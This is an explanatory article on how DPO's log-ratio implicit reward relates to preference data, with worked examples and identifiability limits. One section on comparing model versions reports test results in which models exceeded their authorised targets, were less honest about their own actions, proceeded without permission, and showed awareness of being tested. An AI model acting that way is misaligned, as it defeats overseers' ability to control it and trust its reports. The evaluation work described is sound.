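# Implicit reward functions of preference-tuned language models, and whether they can be compared across versions

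## What are preference tuning, reference models and reward models?

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. A person, or increasingly another model, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like it more probable. Developers usually apply preference tuning to a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. It can change the model's behaviour a great deal, but no part of the finished network lists the qualities that made responses preferred or how much each one counted.

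It is still possible to get a reward function, a rule that gives every response a numerical score, from a tuned model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the tuned model's probabilities, divided by those of the model from which tuning began, can serve as one, and they built a training method, DPO, on this idea. Anyone with access to both models can compute such a score for each new version that a developer produces. It is much less clear whether comparing these scores reveals anything about the versions' objectives, and the answer depends on details of how the training works.

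### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its tokens:

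$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_t$ its $t$-th token. If a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. Such products shrink fast (200 tokens with probability 0.5 each give about $6 \times 10^{-61}$), so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this sum as what DPO software computes in practice.

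The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a distribution like this over possible actions is called a policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an action can be a token, a step of an argument, or the whole response, and that standard DPO uses the whole response. Because the probabilities add up to one, training cannot raise the probability of one response without lowering that of others. A model can therefore become less likely to give an answer even if no training example counted against it.

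### Three stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, so it becomes good at imitating that text, including its faults. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers about the subject. Similarly, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but not reproduce them.

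In supervised fine-tuning, the second stage, developers train the model on prompts paired with high-quality responses. This teaches it the basics of following instructions. The drawback is that people have to write the responses, and they often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one.

In the third stage, preference tuning, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers draw two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, labellers mark one of them as preferred, and the pairs become the training data. The fine-tuned model also serves as the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the fixed starting point against which trainers measure change during tuning. Often the trainers use a public preference dataset and do not have the model that generated its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues make a stand-in by fine-tuning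 a model on the preferred responses alone. The reference model is therefore partly a matter of choice, and anything measured against it depends on that choice.

According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models, the developers took the preferred responses from a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The preferred response in each pair is therefore the one the larger model wrote. This is probably a decent proxy for quality, but a reward function fitted to such pairs is not a direct record of what people like.

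### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons are not scores, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, on which each response has some underlying reward $r(x, y)$. The chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, written $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, is then

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In terms of odds, the labeller favours $y_1$ by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ to $e^{r(x,y_2)}$. Take two responses whose rewards differ by 0.69. Since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2, the odds are two to one and the better response wins with probability 2/3. A gap of zero gives a coin toss, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so rewards of 5.69 and 5 predict exactly what rewards of 0.69 and 0 predict, which leaves part of the reward function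 undetermined.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, labellers who prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three, must prefer A to C four times in five, because the odds multiply. Real labellers may not follow this rule. They may even prefer C to A, in which case no assignment of rewards reproduces their choices.

### The first route: an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning

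Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train an explicit reward model. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. The loss for each pair, which training minimizes, is $-\log \sigma(s_p - s_r)$, where $s_p$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is 0.41 if the preferred response scores 0.69 higher than the rejected one, and 1.10 if it scores 0.69 lower.

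Then the developers train the policy to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. For each prompt the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it saw in training, so a policy that moves away from such text can get high scores that mean little. Without a penalty, the policy may also produce only a few high-scoring answers.

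The KL divergence is the average value of log(p/q) over responses drawn from the tuned model, where p is a response's probability under the tuned model and q is its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the tuned model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Then the divergence is $0.8 \log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \log(0.2/0.5)$, which is $0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$. The direction matters: with the two models swapped, the figure is 0.223. Now let A have a reward of 0.693, let B have none, and set $\beta$ to 1. The objective looks like this for a few different policies:

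| Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the reference model) | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| 0.67 | 0.462 | 0.057 | 0.405 |
| 0.80 | 0.555 | 0.193 | 0.362 |
| 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A policy that always answers A earns the most reward, but the penalty cancels all of it. The best policy answers A two-thirds of the time, or about 59% of the time if $\beta$ rises to 2. The penalty therefore determines where training should stop, as well as slowing it down, and even a perfectly tuned policy sometimes gives the worse answer.

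Real text has too many possible responses to list in a table. Sampling text is a series of discrete draws, which ordinary gradient methods cannot work through, so developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory at once during this phase: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that helps assign credit to individual tokens. They describe the procedure as computationally demanding and hard to keep stable.

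### The second route: direct preference optimization

DPO uses the same preference pairs and, in theory, solves the same penalised objective, but it has no separate reward network. Instead, it computes a score from the policy and the reference model, and trains the policy so that this score ranks the two responses in each pair as the labellers did. This makes training a classification problem on a fixed dataset. DPO needs two models in memory instead of four, and in its standard form the policy generates no new text during training.

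The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as training the policy directly on preference data, without training a reward model. Lambert writes that DPO is, at its core, learning a reward model, and that people commonly misunderstand this. Both descriptions are right, because DPO doesn't train a second network, but its Bradley–Terry loss uses the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's in the same way it would use the output of an explicit reward model.

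DPO needed little compute, so it spread quickly once people had found workable settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert lists models that used DPO or one of its variants, starting with Zephyr-β in October 2023 and including Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B.

After RLHF, a developer still has the explicit reward model and can query it, though it is another neural network and no easier to interpret than the policy. A developer who uses DPO has only the policy and the reference model.

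### Why versions are hard to compare

Some programs have a written objective. A route planner, for example, might minimise travel time in minutes plus twice the tolls in euros. If the next version changes "twice" to "five times", anyone who reads the two formulas can see that the planner will now accept up to five extra minutes to save a euro, instead of two. They can also work out, without running either version, every journey on which the two would choose different routes.

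Two versions of a language model have no such coefficients to compare. Developers can inspect both sets of weights, but subtracting one from the other gives billions of small differences, none of which is a coefficient on something like tolls. They therefore run the versions on the same tests and compare their behaviour. One test in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), measured whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to proceed without permission. The company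 released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

This kind of testing caught a real regression, so it is worth doing. But it covers only the situations someone thought to test, and it works less well when a model can tell a test from ordinary use. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

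### The log ratio as a candidate

What one would like is a quantity closer to the route planner's formula, with the same definition for every version and a value for any response whatever. The score inside DPO is an obvious candidate. Its core is the log ratio,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

which is positive for responses that tuning has made more probable and negative for those it has made less so. In the example with two responses, where tuning moved A from 0.5 to 0.8, the log ratio of A is 0.47 and that of B is −0.92. For real text it takes one pass through each model and a subtraction, and it works equally well on a response that neither model would ever be likely to write. Someone who can use a model only through a chat window cannot compute it, since it requires the probabilities themselves. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log ratio is what Rafailov and colleagues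 call the implicit reward, a name that they justify by a short derivation from the penalised objective.

The log ratio measures how much tuning changed the probability of a response, not how likely the tuned model is to produce it. If the reference model gave a response a probability of 0.99, its log ratio cannot exceed about 0.01, however strongly the labellers preferred it. If tuning raised the probability of another response from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log ratio is 6.9, but the tuned model will still hardly ever produce it.

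## Why can a ratio of probabilities be read as a reward?

RLHF maximises a penalised objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This objective has an exact solution, a formula for the best policy in terms of the reward and the reference model. Solving that formula for the reward gives β times the log ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

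### The best policy under the penalised objective

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one average. Write $\ell_\pi(x,y)$ for the log ratio of a response under a policy $\pi$. For a single prompt the objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \ell_\pi(x,y) \,\big].$$

Each response contributes its reward minus a penalty for having become more probable than it was in the reference model. If it has become less probable, the penalty is negative and increases its contribution.

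Suppose that reward minus charge were higher for one response than for another. The policy could then gain by moving a little probability from the worse response to the better one, so it would not yet be the best policy. Each such move raises the charge on the better response and lowers it on the other, and there is nothing left to gain once reward minus charge is the same for every response. If $v(x)$ is this common value, then $r(x,y) - \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) = v(x)$ for every $y$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The probabilities must also add up to one, which fixes $v(x)$ at $\beta \log Z(x)$ and gives

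$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by the sum of these products over all responses. This sum, $Z(x)$, is called the normaliser, or partition function. It can differ between prompts but is the same for all responses to one prompt.

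The argument about moving probability shows what the best policy has to look like. In an appendix to the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues prove that it really is the best, and the only best. Their proof amounts to rewriting the objective, for any policy $\pi$, as

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for AI agents, with a whole sequence of steps in place of the response.

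### A worked example

In an example where β is 1, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A has a reward of ln 2 (about 0.693), and B and C each have a reward of zero.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Tuned probability | Log ratio | Log ratio + ln 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
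| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.288 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.200 | −0.405 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.133 | −0.405 | 0 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 1.5, which is $Z$, and dividing each one by $Z$ gives the tuned probabilities. The tuned policy's average reward minus its penalty is 0.405, or ln 1.5, which agrees with the proof.

B and C have equal rewards, so they keep the three-to-two ratio they had in the reference model. In general, the tuned odds between two responses are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$.

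A's probability depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, it rises to 0.999.

### An older result, and what it has to do with evidence

The formula for the best policy is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work that goes back to a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites Jaques and colleagues for the objective, which they used in 2017 under the name "conservative fine-tuning".

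Korbak, Perez and Buckley's contribution is to interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability for each possibility before the evidence comes in. One multiplies each prior probability by a number for how well that possibility fits the evidence, then divides by the sum of these products to get the posterior. The formula has exactly this form, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the tuned policy as the posterior. In the example, the prior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the evidence favours A over each of the others by two to one.

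A ratio of probabilities can serve as a reward because dividing a posterior by its prior leaves only the evidence, up to a common factor. Here the evidence is the exponential of the reward, so taking the logarithm recovers the reward. β, the weight of the penalty, sets how strong the evidence is. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one comes close to treating the evidence as certain.

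Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximizing reward without the penalty has a degenerate optimum in which the policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this.

Without the penalty, the size of A's lead in reward also cannot be worked out from the optimal policy, because always answering A is best whether the lead is 0.01 or 100. With the penalty, the size of the lead determines how far A's probability rises, so the formula can be reversed to recover the lead.

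The Bayesian account describes where training ends up but not how it gets there. For instance, Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not explain why Bai and colleagues found that average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

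The first term on the right, β times the log ratio, is the implicit reward. The second is a single number for each prompt. For real text, nobody can compute it exactly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. In the example it is ln 1.5, and adding it to the log ratios gives the original rewards, as the last column of the table shows. The log ratios alone still give the correct differences between rewards, so they show that A is 0.693 above B and C.

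The signs of the log ratios are not meaningful, however. B and C have negative log ratios although their rewards are zero. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average log ratio over the reference model's own responses is minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the tuned one, so it cannot be positive. In the example it is −0.059.

They also saw this in training when they ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with a dataset of Reddit summaries. The implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses alone, the average implicit reward of those responses has to fall. A negative implicit reward therefore doesn't mean that labellers disliked a response.

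### From the reward to a training loss

So far the reward has been given. In preference tuning it is unknown, and developers have only the labellers' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference of their rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so when one subtracts them it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

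For A and B, the difference is 0.288 + 0.405 = 0.693, and $\sigma(0.693)$ is 2/3. The rewards of ln 2 and zero give the same value.

The cancellation is what makes DPO practical, because it removes the one quantity that nobody can compute. The formula now links the labellers' choices directly to the best policy. That policy is unknown, so Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (θ stands for the network's weights), in its place and adjust the weights until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. For a dataset of prompts $x$ with preferred responses $y_p$ and rejected responses $y_r$, the DPO loss is

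$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_p,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_p) - \beta\, \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with β times the log ratio as the score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the KL penalty now enters only through the reference model.

To see how training finds the right gap between two implicit rewards, suppose labellers compare A with B many times and choose A two times out of three. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so all log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Each label for A then widens the gap between A's implicit reward and B's, and each label for B narrows it. The strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{preferred}})$, where $r$ is a response's implicit reward, so a label has more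 effect when the current implicit rewards contradict it.

When the gap is zero, every label pushes on it equally hard, and the gap grows because there are twice as many labels for A as for B. At a gap of 0.693, each label for A has a weight of 1/3 and each label for B has a weight of 2/3, so the pushes balance and training stops. The average loss is then 0.637, and it would rise to 0.794 if the gap grew to 2.

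The weighting also seems to matter in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that simply raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On the summarisation task, its output broke down into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

The published DPO code returns each response's implicit reward along with the loss, so anyone who trains with it gets these rewards as a by-product.

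### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real policy is a network of limited size, and developers often add restrictions such as weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF with the labellers' true reward can have different optima even when the same restriction of this kind applies to both.

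Training also has to reach the optimum. If it stopped early in the example, with A at 0.6, B at 0.24 and C at 0.16, the log ratios would be 0.182, −0.223 and −0.223. The gap between A and B would be 0.405 instead of 0.693, so the implicit rewards would predict that labellers choose A over B only three times in five.

The two models and the data need shared support, meaning they cover the same responses. If the reference model gave a response a probability of zero, its log ratio would be undefined. Language models rarely give a probability of exactly zero, so responses that no comparison covers are a more serious concern. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

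If the data compare only A with B, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35 has the same loss as the correct policy, because A is still 3⅓ times as probable as B. C has the highest log ratio of the three, 0.560, although its reward is zero and no labeller saw it.

β has to be known too. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default elsewhere. A log ratio of 2 corresponds to an implicit reward of 1 with the first setting and 0.2 with the second. Someone who has both models but not the training settings can work out the rewards only up to this factor.

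Finally, the labels have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and labellers must sometimes disagree. If everyone who compares A with B chooses A, widening the reward gap between them always lowers the loss, so there is no finite reward to recover. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which affects the loss in the same way as unanimity. Hu and colleagues show that the exact minimiser then does not depend on the reference model. A later section covers experiments on how closely real training meets all these conditions.

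### Two claims that sound alike

People who describe DPO often conflate two claims. The first is that the trained policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. The second is that this implicit reward matches the reward behind the labellers' choices, up to a constant for each prompt.

The optimality claim is true however $\pi$ was produced, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Substituting $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ into the formula for the best policy makes $e^{r/\beta}$ equal to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference probabilities then cancel, so $Z(x)$ is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, and the formula returns $\pi$.

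A policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.1 each and C 0.8 is exactly optimal for rewards of −1.609, −1.099 and 1.386, which are its log ratios to the reference model. This would be true even if a software bug had produced the policy, and it holds for any other value of β if the rewards are scaled to match. We therefore learn very little about a model from the fact that it is optimal for its implicit reward, which matters when asking whether that reward is the model's objective.

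The recovery claim is much stronger than the optimality claim, and it can be false. The policy that stopped early, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16, is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, in which A leads by 0.405. But A leads by 0.693 in the labellers' reward, so the recovery claim is false for this policy.

Rafailov and colleagues write that the optimal policy for the implicit reward is $\pi_\theta$, which is true without any assumptions about training. Lambert's claim that DPO steps exactly to the solution set by β is about the true optimum of the RLHF objective, and it depends on all the conditions above.

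### Splitting the log ratio into tokens

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log ratio of the response is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

The sum of the terms is the right reward for the whole response, but a single term is generally not the reward for its token. Colouring each token by its term therefore doesn't reliably show which words the labellers liked.

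Suppose the prompt asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and it does not. Response A is "Not Mondays", B is "Not sure" and C is "Probably open". Each word is one token, and the probabilities and rewards are the same as before. The reference model begins with "Not" 80% of the time and the tuned policy 86.7% of the time, so the log ratio for this first token is 0.080.

But "Not" has no reward of its own, since B also begins with it and has a reward of zero. It became more probable because the policy can still produce "Mondays" after it.

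In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues give the general rule. Let $V$ be the future value of a part-written response, meaning β times the logarithm of the average of $e^{(\text{reward still to come})/\beta}$ over the reference model's ways of finishing it. Before the first token, $V$ is $\beta \log Z(x)$. After the last token it is zero. For the optimal policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})} = r_t + V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}},$$

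where $r_t$ is the token's own reward. In the museum example, $V$ is 0.405 at the start, 0.486 after "Not" and zero after "Probably". The token terms are as follows, with small differences due to rounding:

| Token | Own reward | Change in future value | Token term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 0 | +0.080 | 0.080 |
| "Mondays" (after "Not") | 0.693 | −0.486 | 0.208 |
| "sure" (after "Not") | 0 | −0.486 | −0.486 |
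| "Probably" | 0 | −0.405 | −0.405 |
| "open" (after "Probably") | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Mondays" receives the whole reward of 0.693, but its token term is only 0.208, because a good ending is already quite likely once the policy has written "Not". "Probably" has a reward of zero but a strongly negative term, because it rules out the good ending. Summing the terms over a whole response cancels the intermediate future values and leaves the total reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the earlier formula.

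In standard RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished response, so every token before the last has a reward of zero and its term is just the change in future value.

Comparisons of whole responses cannot determine the rewards of single tokens. Suppose we lower the rewards of "Mondays" and "sure" by 0.3 each and raise the reward of "Not" by 0.3. The three responses would keep the same rewards, so the best policy and all its token terms would also stay the same.

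Token terms may still be useful for finding mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token terms of their DPO-trained model changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. This fits the rule, since a wrong salary lowers the expected quality of the whole summary at that token. The result is qualitative and based on a handful of examples with one small model, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

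## What do preference comparisons determine, and what do they leave open?

Even a perfectly trained policy has an implicit reward that matches the labellers' reward only up to one constant per prompt, because labellers would make the same choices whatever the constant's value. Preference data also leave open the units of the reward. When labellers disagree in certain ways, the data also leave open whether any single reward function fits their choices.

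### One free constant per prompt

Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to estimate players' strength from the results of their games. Players' scores, like rewards, are determined only up to a constant.

For players this is a minor problem. The comparison graph has a point for each player and a line between any two who have played each other. If the graph is connected, meaning that one can get from any player to any other along the lines, the chances of winning determine all the scores up to a single constant, because the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C gives the gap between A and C. Statisticians settle the constant by convention. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), they usually make the scores add up to zero or give one player a score of zero.

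In preference data for language models, labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so no line in the graph joins responses to different prompts. The graph therefore has at least one separate piece per prompt, and each piece has its own free constant. With 1,000 prompts and two responses to each, there are 2,000 rewards, but the comparisons determine only the 1,000 gaps within pairs, which leaves 1,000 constants free. The rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + c(x)$ predict the same choices for any function $c$ of the prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also shows. The implicit reward differs from the labellers' reward by one such shift, $\beta \log Z(x)$.

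The argument so far assumes that we know the exact choice probabilities. Determining the scores from a limited number of votes requires a stronger condition, which Ford proved in 1957. However we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If this fails for some division, either nobody has compared the two groups or one group has lost every comparison with the other (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*).

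A pair of responses with a single vote always fails Ford's condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts typical preference data, where each response appears in just one comparison, with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models answered better. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

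### What a shared network adds

Reward models can learn from such sparse data because a single network scores every response, so training on a comparison for one prompt also affects the scores on others.

Suppose a simple network gives a response 0.5 points for each source it cites, plus $w$ points if the prompt is about medicine. Training can learn the 0.5, because responses to the same prompt cite different numbers of sources, but it cannot learn $w$, because both responses in a pair get the same $w$ and it cancels. Training will leave $w$ at its starting value, or weight decay will shrink it towards zero. The 0.5 also applies across prompts, so if $w$ is zero, a medical answer with three sources scores 1.5 points more than a poem with none, although no labeller compared the two.

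Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a numerical summary of the prompt and response, a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns the reward up to an additive constant as the amount of data grows. Their set-up allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Without such comparisons, the data could not determine the reward up to a single constant, because adding any function of the prompt $c(x)$ to the network's output would leave the loss on every pair unchanged.

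Still, the shifts in real reward models are not arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, and used each to pick the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to 378 prompts. Human annotators had rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The picked responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, which changes the shift but not the ranking within any prompt. When the responses were picked using these adjusted scores, their average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained on pairwise preferences.

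The raw shifts must therefore have carried some information about which prompts had good responses. I suspect it comes from qualities like the cited sources above, which vary both within and between prompts, although Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test this. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee that the shifts carry this information, and another network with the same loss could have quite different shifts.

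### The scale comes from the noise

The Bradley–Terry model can turn choices into reward gaps of a definite size because it assumes a definite amount of error. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Each response has a fixed true reward, each labeller sees that reward plus their own error, and the difference between the errors on two responses follows the standard logistic distribution.

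A Bradley–Terry fit sets the units of reward by assuming that labellers' errors have a standard size, so it can't distinguish noisier labellers from labellers with weaker preferences. If the errors are twice that size, labellers facing a true reward gap of 2 pick the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the fit gives a gap of 1.

The inferred gaps also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. If the errors are normal, as in the Thurstone model, choice rates of 88% and 73% correspond to gaps of 1.18 and 0.62, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 2.

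Suppose a developer tunes one version of a model on choices by careful labellers, and the next on choices by labellers with the same values who are in a hurry and make errors twice as large. If training works perfectly and uses the same β, every gap in the second version's implicit reward will be half as large. Someone who compares the gaps directly might conclude that the new version values everything half as much, when only the labellers' working conditions have changed.

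Dividing all reward gaps by two keeps their proportions, but noise that differs between comparisons can distort them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds of a choice as the true gap times an attention multiplier, plus a default tendency towards one response. Two answers may be hard to tell apart because they are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that takes an hour to find. With no default tendency, a true gap of 4 and an attention multiplier of 0.1 give log odds of 0.4, so only about 60% of labellers choose the better answer. A true gap of 0.4 with full attention gives the same result. Choices alone determine only the product of the gap and the multiplier, so collecting more of them does not separate the two.

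People can differ widely in how strongly the same gap affects their choices. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments by 25 people on which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The effect of a given gap on the log odds was six times as large for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, but I see no reason to expect essay labellers to be more uniform.

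In the same data, a single choice gave almost no information about the size of a gap, but the time a person took gave some, falling on average from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on such signals. It treats quicker choices as stronger preferences, but ranks comparisons only within a group, such as those by one labeller, because people differ in speed. In simulations with artificial response times, it needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to perform as well.

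### Which reward functions fit the same data?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what many kinds of data determine about a reward function, assuming unlimited data. In their setting, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a chat model, the state can be the conversation so far, the action can be the next response, and the new state includes the user's reply.

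Their main tool is the invariance partition (Definition 2.1), which groups reward functions that give the same result when we compute something from them, such as choice probabilities or the best policy. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards 0.693, 0 and 0. For Bradley–Terry probabilities, the rewards 5.693, 5 and 5 belong to the same group. The rewards 1.386, 0 and 0 do not, because labellers would then choose A over B four times in five instead of two times in three. But if labellers never made errors, all three reward functions would be in one group, because A would always win.

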